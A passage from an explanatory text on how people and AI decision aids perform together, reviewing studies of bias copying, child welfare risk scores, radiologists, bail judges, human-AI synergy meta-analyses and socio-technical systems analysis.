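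People who saw answers from other humans showed no such drift, partly because the humans' answers were less biased and partly because people react differently to a machine. Participants changed their answer 11% of the time when they disagreed with another person, but 32% of the time when they disagreed with human answers that the researchers had presented as an AI's.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points increased their own overestimation from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. Asking staff whether a system has affected their judgement may therefore reveal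 little.

In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were White men. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. The figure did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

The experiments cover only one turn of the feedback loop. The researchers did not retrain the model on the answers of people it had influenced, so they did not measure whether the bias would keep growing. They also do not know how long the effect on people lasts.

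### Hiring with a biased recommender

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants in the United States to choose job candidates for interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Their names and club memberships suggested that two were White and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone picked that candidate.

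Participants saw no AI advice in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés. They also tested the reverse of that bias.

For the better-paid jobs, the chance that a participant picked more White than non-White candidates was as follows.

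| AI recommendation | Chance of picking more White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-White candidates | 25% |
| Severely biased towards non-White candidates | 9% |

The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time in one version and 26% in the other, and participants reproduced its bias almost exactly. They resisted slightly when the bias was severe.

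The 90% figure makes the effect on each candidate sound larger than it was. In the rounds that counted, participants had picked three of the four qualified people, so picking more White candidates always meant picking two White and one non-White. Without AI, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. With the AI that recommended only White candidates, a White candidate's chance rose to about 95% and an equally qualified non-White candidate's fell to about 55%, which is still a serious disadvantage.

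The four candidates were equally strong, so their résumés gave participants no reason to reject the AI's choice, and its recommendation worked as a tie-breaker. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would follow a biased system when it recommends someone clearly weaker. Participants also saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased set of recommendations, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter using the same software for months would have more chance to notice one, but only if they kept track of who was recommended.

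*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) quotes Wilson as saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Participants who considered the AI's recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for badly paid ones. When severe bias went against those stereotypes, their choices shifted by 49 points. They may have noticed the familiar kind of bias and missed the unfamiliar one.

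The university also reported that bias dropped 13% among people who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations. The evidence is weak, because none of the paper's individual comparisons between people who took the test first and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected an AI system's errors. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using public records on a family, such as past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the score for the risk that the child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the call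 worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries return zero, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores for reports up to December 2017 with the scores the model should have given.

The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that should have scored 18 or more for removal, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also used their own judgement when scores were wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families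 they visited whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reasons for their suspicions.

The workers were much better at catching scores that were too low, which could leave a child in danger, than scores that were too high, which could send an investigator to a family unnecessarily. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. When the tool wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports marked as mandatory. Fear of missing an abused child may explain why they corrected fewer of the inflated scores, though the study could not test this.

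Like Ana in the fraud office, the workers had independent information. They had the details of the call, which the score did not use, and they could look up the correct records in the county's data system. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would catch as many errors.

### A racial gap and a corrected dataset

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined racial disparities in the same county by comparing the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that their data had problems, including an identifier that sometimes confused different children, and sent a new dataset. The researchers published new results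 in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Original analysis | Corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black / White children investigated | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Workers with the tool: Black / White | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Workers before the tool: Black / White | 52.5% / 41.2% | 50.5% / 42.7% |
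| Accuracy: tool alone / workers with the tool | 51.0% / 46.5% | 48.4% / 50.4% |

In the corrected figures, the racial gap in investigation rates is 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 for workers using it. The workers' gap is smaller partly because they investigated fewer children overall, but the ratio between the groups is smaller too. Workers investigated Black children 1.16 times as often as White children, compared with 1.36 times if the tool alone had been followed.

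The gap was 7.8 points before the tool, so workers kept the tool's larger gap out of their decisions but barely reduced their own. The figures also don't establish which gap was right, because nobody knows how many of the children the county did not investigate were in danger.

The accuracy comparison between the tool and the workers reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate. They had measured accuracy by the outcomes the tool predicts, such as removal from home, which an investigation can make more likely.

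Workers sometimes departed from the tool by ignoring old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the researchers' summary, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

### A randomised trial in Colorado

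These studies were retrospective, but Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children reported to child protection services. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. The teams could see a score for a random set of families, from 1 to 20, that predicted the child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The model used the family's history but not the current allegation, and the teams read the report aloud before looking at the score.

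The score reduced later harm to children, measured by an index of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a tenth of the difference between children the county placed in foster care and those it did not. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, though that estimate is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which the team's notes expressed uncertainty. With the score, the notes for children with more history referred more often to what was new or had happened before. Grimon and Mills suggest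 that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the current allegation fitted that history. Following the score mechanically would have wasted what workers learned this way. Even a child with the top score of 20 had only a 48% predicted chance of removal.

In this county, the score may have corrected a human bias. Teams without it were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at the same risk level, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

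### Why reviewers corrected some errors and copied others

In the studies where people copied an AI system's bias, they had little information to correct it with. They saw faces for half a second, or chose between equally strong job candidates. In the child welfare studies, workers knew about the current allegation and the model did not. They could use the model's score for what they knew less well, and reject it when the allegation contradicted it.

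Independent information helps people correct an AI's errors only if they use it. Skitka's students had reliable gauges on their screens and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Doctors could examine the patients whom the American health algorithm had scored, but they corrected little of its racial bias. The Colorado teams heard the allegation read aloud before they saw the score, which probably made the allegation harder to overlook.

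Another difference between the studies is that the people who copied the bias were online participants doing unfamiliar tasks, while the child welfare workers were trained staff making real decisions. An experiment that gave independent information to only some of the people doing the same task would separate the effect of that information from the effects of training and high stakes.

Child welfare workers also share many records with the model, which limits what they can correct. The technical fault in Allegheny distorted the score but left the records intact, so workers could check the score against them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* reports the criticism that the child welfare system watches some families too closely, and that this bias becomes embedded in tools such as Allegheny's. If a file is thick because officials have watched the family closely for years, the worker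 and the model both rely on that file, and the worker, like Carol, may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

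## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

Social workers in the Colorado trial protected children better with a risk score than without one. An institution deciding how to use AI also needs to know how well the software would do on its own, because the best arrangement might leave some decisions entirely to people or entirely to the software.

### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that people with AI do better than the better of the two alone. Let *L* be the loss, which adds up the errors made on the same set of cases and counts worse errors more heavily. Then there is augmentation when

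*L*(together) < *L*(person),

and synergy when

*L*(together) < the smaller of *L*(person) and *L*(AI).

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define synergy in this way but call it complementarity.

Whether people and AI together decide better than either alone depends on how the institution weighs different errors. Suppose a caseworker, a model and the two together each decide the same 1,000 benefit claims.

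| | Honest claims refused | Frauds missed | Loss if both errors are equally bad | Loss if a wrong refusal is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 5 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Model | 10 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| Together | 8 | 7 | 15 | 39 |

If a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong approval, the caseworker decides better with the model's help than without it (augmentation), but not better than the model alone (no synergy). The office would then do best to let the model decide alone. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad, the caseworker alone does better than the model or the two together.

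### Two reviews of the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 results in total.

The experiments scored performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, and corrects slightly for small samples. If people average 68 points alone and 74 with AI, and the standard deviation is 12, *g* is about 0.5. In this example, if the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it.

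Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The earlier review mostly covered other kinds of AI, and the two reviews share almost no studies.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | *g* = 0.64 (370 results) | *g* = 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Synergy | *g* = −0.23 (370 results) | *g* = −0.35 (171 results) |

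In both reviews, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but on average worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The 2026 figure for synergy is lower, but the margins of error overlap, so synergy has not necessarily become rarer.

The synergy figure for 2026 comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Eight of the 54 had unusually extreme results, and without them the figure is −0.20. The method may also account for a little of the shortfall, because the baseline is the higher of the human-only and AI-only scores in each experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly luck. For two equally good performers measured on 50 people each, this would lower *g* by about 0.08.

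The augmentation figures may be too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

### How AI agents chose the studies

AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 review. They started from 1,759 records, which the researchers had found by searching two databases and the reference lists of 12 earlier reviews. The agents then looked up every paper that cited or was cited by an included study, and repeated this as they included more studies. That produced 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another read the full texts, kept 420, and extracted the average scores, their spread and the number of participants. The agents repeat the process regularly, so the published estimates change as new studies appear.

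A paper qualified only if it was peer-reviewed, written in English, and reported an experiment that measured people both with and without generative AI. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably tested models that are now outdated.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check 30 at each stage. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these checks were small, and that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

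### Why the averages say little about any one office

In both reviews, more than 90% of the variation in results came from differences between the experiments, such as in the task, the people and the AI system, rather than from chance.

One important difference was whether people or the AI did better alone. In the 2024 review, synergy was positive (*g* = 0.46) where people did better and negative (−0.54) where the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

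| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. On the hotel reviews, people did barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (effect size −0.27). They did better when creating content such as text (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Most institutional judgements, such as refusing a claim, are choices between fixed options.

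The 2026 review found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task. It also found that explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation, whereas the 2024 review found they made no difference. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so these factors may not have caused the differences in results.

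### Why a better AI makes synergy harder

When a person and an AI system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the pair can gain by choosing the right answer. Choosing by coin toss would not help, because the pair's accuracy would then be the average of their individual accuracies.

If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 of every 100 questions. The AI is right on 18 of those 26, so the pair must choose correctly in more than 69% of disagreements to beat the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the pair must choose correctly in more than 92% of them.

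A person and an AI have less to gain from working together when they tend to get the same questions wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of questions, and always picking the right answer when they disagree would make them 96% accurate. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they disagree on only 16%, and their maximum accuracy is 88%.

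The pair also needs a way to tell who is right. Suppose they go with whoever is more confident, and that this is right in 70% of disagreements. They would be right about 86% of the time if their errors were independent and 83% if their errors were correlated. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, they would stay at 80%.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) develops this into a general limit. In its model, once the partners' errors are correlated beyond a threshold, no rule that uses only their answers and their confidence can outperform the better partner. The paper's simple formula puts the threshold at roughly the partners' accuracy, but it holds only when both are barely better than guessing. For more accurate partners, the threshold also depends on how well each one's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The limit does not cover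 discussions in which the partners reach an answer that neither had at first.

### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a condition that an institution can check in its own records. Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer that the person and the AI share. Synergy then occurs exactly when two things are true:

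- When the person keeps their own answer against the AI's, they are right more often than wrong.
- When the person switches to the AI's answer, they are also right more often than wrong.

The researchers applied this approach to seven sets of medical decisions in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI was real in two sets and simulated in the other five. Synergy occurred in three sets, and in all three the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the AI.

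| | Risk of bleeding in the gut | Growths in the bowel |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer against the AI: right / wrong | 410 / 649 | 954 / 251 |
| Switched to the AI's answer: right / wrong | 376 / 75 | 827 / 540 |
| Accuracy of doctors alone | 73% | 77% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 83% | 73% |
| Accuracy of doctors with AI | 78% | 80% |

In the bleeding study, when doctors disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were wrong 61% of the time. With the AI's help, the doctors were five percentage points more accurate than alone, but they would have been ten points more accurate if they had always followed it.

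In Campagner and colleagues' figures for all four sets without synergy, doctors who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer more often than they switched. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong usually kept theirs too. This suggests that doctors trusted the AI too little, at least after committing to their own diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes users too reliant on it to correct its errors.

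### Learning when to trust the AI

People can hardly learn when an AI system is reliable unless they find out which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice.

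Average synergy was positive with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and negative without it (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive if the user never finds out that it was wrong.

None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment did, but it combined feedback with payment for right answers.

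### Radiologists who underused a good AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether professional expertise lets people and AI together decide better than either alone. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI system's estimated probability of each condition, and some with both. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays in all four ways, at least two weeks apart.

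Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, though it had only the X-ray. Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' combined opinion. AI advice did not improve their accuracy on average, though it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's.

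The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

The researchers attribute this to a combination of mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model,

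final odds = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*,

where *b* and *d* would both be 1 for someone who weighed the evidence correctly. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1, but their *b* was lower.

For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 3 to 7. The AI gives a score that is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it. If this evidence were entirely new, the odds would become 12 to 7, or a 63% chance. A radiologist with a *b* of 0.5 multiplies the odds by two instead of four and arrives at 46%. But if the AI's score mostly reflects the same shadow the radiologist had already seen, it might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives 39%. The radiologist's 46% would then be too high, even though a *b* of 0.5 counts as giving the AI too little weight.

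Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most patients would do best with a diagnosis from either the radiologist or the AI alone, depending on the AI's own estimate. If radiologists weighed the AI's advice correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both. The AI dates from 2019, and more cases would probably go to the AI alone with a stronger one.

Radiologists can come to rely more on AI as they use it in a hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.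 Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring but does not rule out less careful checking, because few missed clots may be fatal.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

In a large city in the eastern United States, bail judges receive a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It also recommends whether to release the defendant, but the judge decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improved on the recommendations of a version of the tool used from 2016 to early 2020.

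A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one because they release fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the comparison covers everything they are supposed to take into account.

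The selective labels problem described earlier makes this comparison difficult, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes are missing. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all, some or none of the detained defendants would have behaved well.

The researchers filled the gap by comparing judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, one judge releases 75%, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. A second judge releases 85%, with a misconduct rate of 17%, and a third releases 95%, with a rate of 19%. The rate rises two points for every ten-point increase in releases, so it should be about 20% if everyone with a low score were released, as the algorithm would do. The estimate depends on the trend continuing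 beyond the most lenient judge, but the researchers got similar results with several ways of extending it.

In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but this doesn't establish synergy, because the study did not measure whether they also did better than they would have without the score.

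The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

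Most of these judges would have done better by following the algorithm, but requiring everyone to follow it would have removed the improvements the best judges made. The city could instead restrict overrides by judges with poor records, but it would first need to collect enough cases to identify those judges.

A recommendation can also influence judges beyond the information it contains. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For instance, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

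### What a randomised trial can recover

Randomly choosing the cases in which judges see the score would solve part of the missing outcome problem. Suppose judges with the score decide 1,000 defendants' cases, judges without it decide another 1,000, and each group releases 700 defendants.

| | Released and behaved well | Released and committed misconduct | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the score | 600 | 100 | 300 |
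| Judges with the score | 620 | 80 | 300 |

Because the split is random, each group should contain about the same number, *N*, of people who would behave well if released. Judges without the score wrongly detained *N* − 600 of them, and judges with it wrongly detained *N* − 620. The score therefore saved 20 people from needless detention, whatever *N* is. It also prevented 20 wrong releases.

Such a trial measures augmentation but not synergy. The algorithm never decides alone, so researchers don't learn how defendants whom the judges detained would have behaved if the algorithm had released them. To observe this directly, researchers would have to let the algorithm decide some cases, which a court would be unlikely to allow. Otherwise, they need assumptions like those in the bail study.

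Sentencing decisions are even harder to evaluate. Angelova and colleagues, citing work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, point out that judges may pursue several aims when sentencing. A judge who gives a high-risk offender a short sentence may have misjudged the risk or decided that the crime did not deserve a longer one. A comparison based on reoffending alone would count both as errors.

### What the comparisons cannot measure

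A person and an AI can achieve synergy and still decide poorly, because synergy is measured relative to how well each does alone. For example, if the person is right 55% of the time, the AI 56%, and the two together 58%, they have achieved synergy, but 58% accuracy would be too low for deciding who loses their income.

Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose an AI system is right for 88% of patients in every group and doctors alone do worse. Together, the doctors and the AI are right for 91% of 900 majority patients and 70% of 100 minority patients. They make nine more correct decisions than the AI alone, so there is synergy, but their accuracy for the minority is 18 percentage points lower than the AI's.

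The reviews pool many measures of performance, but average accuracy does not show whether the remaining errors are minor or disastrous. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping people in a process they make less accurate on average if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. The pooled figures also leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, and do not measure whether people lose skills after years of using the software.

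Ferrario and colleagues add that synergy doesn't account for the demands of achieving it, such as longer decisions, extra training and constant monitoring. It can also be measured only after the correct answers are known, so a caseworker cannot use it to judge whether to trust the score on the next file. Past results may no longer apply once the supplier updates the model or staff change how they use it.

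## Why analyse the whole system instead of comparing human with machine?

An office that tests its caseworkers and a model on the same files learns which of them made fewer mistakes on those files. Many researchers think it should study the whole process instead. They treat the office as a socio-technical system, meaning that its people, tools, rules and organisation form one unit that produces the outcome. Their case rests on four claims:

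- The model's output already contains human choices.
- The person's judgement already reflects the model's output.
- The organisation determines what information both of them get and what they can do with it.
- The error rate of the person or the model alone therefore does not predict the error rate of the process.

### Coal mines, control rooms and cockpits

The idea of analysing the whole system comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the industry was mechanising, but productivity was not keeping pace and absence averaged 20%. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) describes how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute, returned to his old colliery and found small groups who swapped jobs and shifts and largely managed themselves. They had few accidents, little absence and high output. In the rest of the pit, large crews worked a long coal face,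 each man had one task, and supervisors coordinated the work.

In *Socio-technical approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace the socio-technical approach to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper. That paper covered only the conventional mining method, because the regional coal board objected to any mention of the self-managing groups. Chen and Metcalf give a tidier account in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, in which a mine owner was the researchers' client and their findings helped to repair the damage done by new machines. By Trist's account, the mines were publicly owned, the researchers gained access through Bamforth, and the board stopped the research.

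Trist's team later found better evidence in Durham, where they compared two coal faces with similar conditions, equipment and workers. Self-managing groups of 40 to 50 men produced 25% more coal at lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absence.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied people who supervise automatic machinery. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but designers make errors too, and they leave operators with whatever tasks they could not automate. Operators must then take over when something unusual happens, with less practice than before. Bainbridge also points out that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a screen on which little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies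 of 'human factors'*, extend the argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods proposed a new way to analyse people working with machines. Baxter explains in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that the basic unit of this analysis is the "joint cognitive system", such as a person using a tool. Analysts ask what this unit does and why, instead of studying the person and the machine separately.

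In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins (1995) argues that even very detailed knowledge of each pilot would not be enough to explain how an airliner's crew lands safely. As the aircraft slows, the crew must change the shape of its wings at the right speeds, which depend on its weight. On the MD-80, one pilot picks the card for that weight from a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds, for example, lists 227 knots as the lowest safe speed before the wings change shape. Both pilots then slide markers on their dials to the listed speeds. Later, they only have to notice the needle approaching a marker.

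A memory test would therefore reveal little about how well the crew handles these speeds. Hutchins describes several cross-checks between the card, the dials and what the pilots say aloud. But if a pilot picks the wrong card, both dials can agree and still be wrong. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the fuel display.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" that researchers fall into when they try to make machine learning fair. One is the framing trap, leaving out part of the system in which fairness has to hold, such as the judge who receives a risk score.

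### How well the four claims hold up

Every model contains human choices, as does every measuring instrument. Those choices deserve attention when another reasonable choice would have changed who suffers from the errors. With the American health algorithm, for example, training it to predict illness instead of cost almost doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group. Selbst and colleagues add that developers often make such choices by accident, because they use whatever data they can get. Software that reads typed postcodes from a form leaves much less room for choice, since almost every developer would want the same answer.

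The effect of AI output on a person's judgement varies widely, so an office has to measure it in its own staff. People who worked with a biased face classifier picked up its bias, while child welfare workers in Allegheny County rejected many wrong scores.

Deskilling happens slowly, so a short experiment would miss it. In the early 1980s, Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on their operators' old manual skills, which later operators would not have. A test of how people work without a new system in its first year may therefore overestimate how well they would manage without it ten years later.

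The two Durham coal faces are good evidence that organisation matters, because the men and machines were similar but the results were very different. However, the men on the better face had more freedom, more varied work and a new pay system all at once, so we cannot tell from the comparison which change made the difference. Individuals matter too. Under the same rules and with the same risk scores, about a tenth of the bail judges in one American city beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did worse.

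Simple arithmetic supports the claim about error rates, within limits. Suppose that a caseworker alone gets a share *a* of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a model gets a share *b* wrong, and both are wrong on a share *o*. If the office always adopts one of their two answers, its own error rate must lie between

*o* and *a* + *b* − *o*.

The office's error rate is lowest if it picks the right answer in every disagreement, and highest if it always picks the wrong one. With a caseworker who is wrong 20% of the time, a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and no shared errors, the office could be wrong anywhere from 0% to 30% of the time. If the caseworker shares all of the model's errors, the range shrinks to between 10% and 20%. The separate error rates limit the office's error rate but do not determine it. In the pooled experiments described earlier, whether the person or the AI did better alone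 also helped predict whether they gained from working together.

A machine's performance can depend on what people know about it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them. Bots were better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with a bot.

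Selbst and colleagues make a similar point about fairness guarantees, which may hold for a tool but not for the institution that uses it. For example, suppose that a risk tool recommends detention for 30% of defendants in each of two ethnic groups, so its developer truthfully reports no disparity. In one group, judges detain 90% of the people the tool flags and 20% of the others. In the other group, they detain 70% and 10%. The court then detains 41% of the first group and 28% of the second.

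### Analysing a wrong refusal

A system analysis begins by setting a boundary, which, as Baxter explains, depends on the purpose of the system and of the analysis. For wrong refusals in the invented benefits office, the boundary should include the payroll database that supplies the office with wages, but probably not the school that trained the caseworkers. The analyst can then ask:

- What harm must the office prevent, and to whom?
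- Where does each piece of information come from, and how old is it?
- What can each person do, and how much time and effort does it take?
- What happens if nobody acts?
- Who finds out that a decision was wrong, and how soon?
- Who can change the rules?

The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed a more formal method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a problem of control, whereas many older methods trace an accident back through a chain of failures. People and devices at several levels act to keep a process within safe limits, and they need feedback to know whether they are succeeding. An accident means the control was inadequate, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

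Suppose the office refuses rent support to the woman who lost her cleaning job, and she loses her flat. She was entitled to the money, but the payroll database still listed her as employed. The harm is that an eligible person lost her home. The office broke the safety limit that it must not refuse anyone without up-to-date evidence that they are ineligible. The analyst then examines each level of control.

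| | What it did | Information it used | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Scored the claim 0.72 | Last month's wage | The date her job ended |
| Caseworker | Refused after ten minutes | The score and the payroll record | Results of earlier appeals |
| Supervisor | Approved the refusal | The same score and record | Evidence from outside the file |
| Manager | Set the threshold and the time limit | Number of frauds caught | Number of honest people refused |
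| Department | Counted the refusal as a saving | Monthly totals | What happened to people after refusal |

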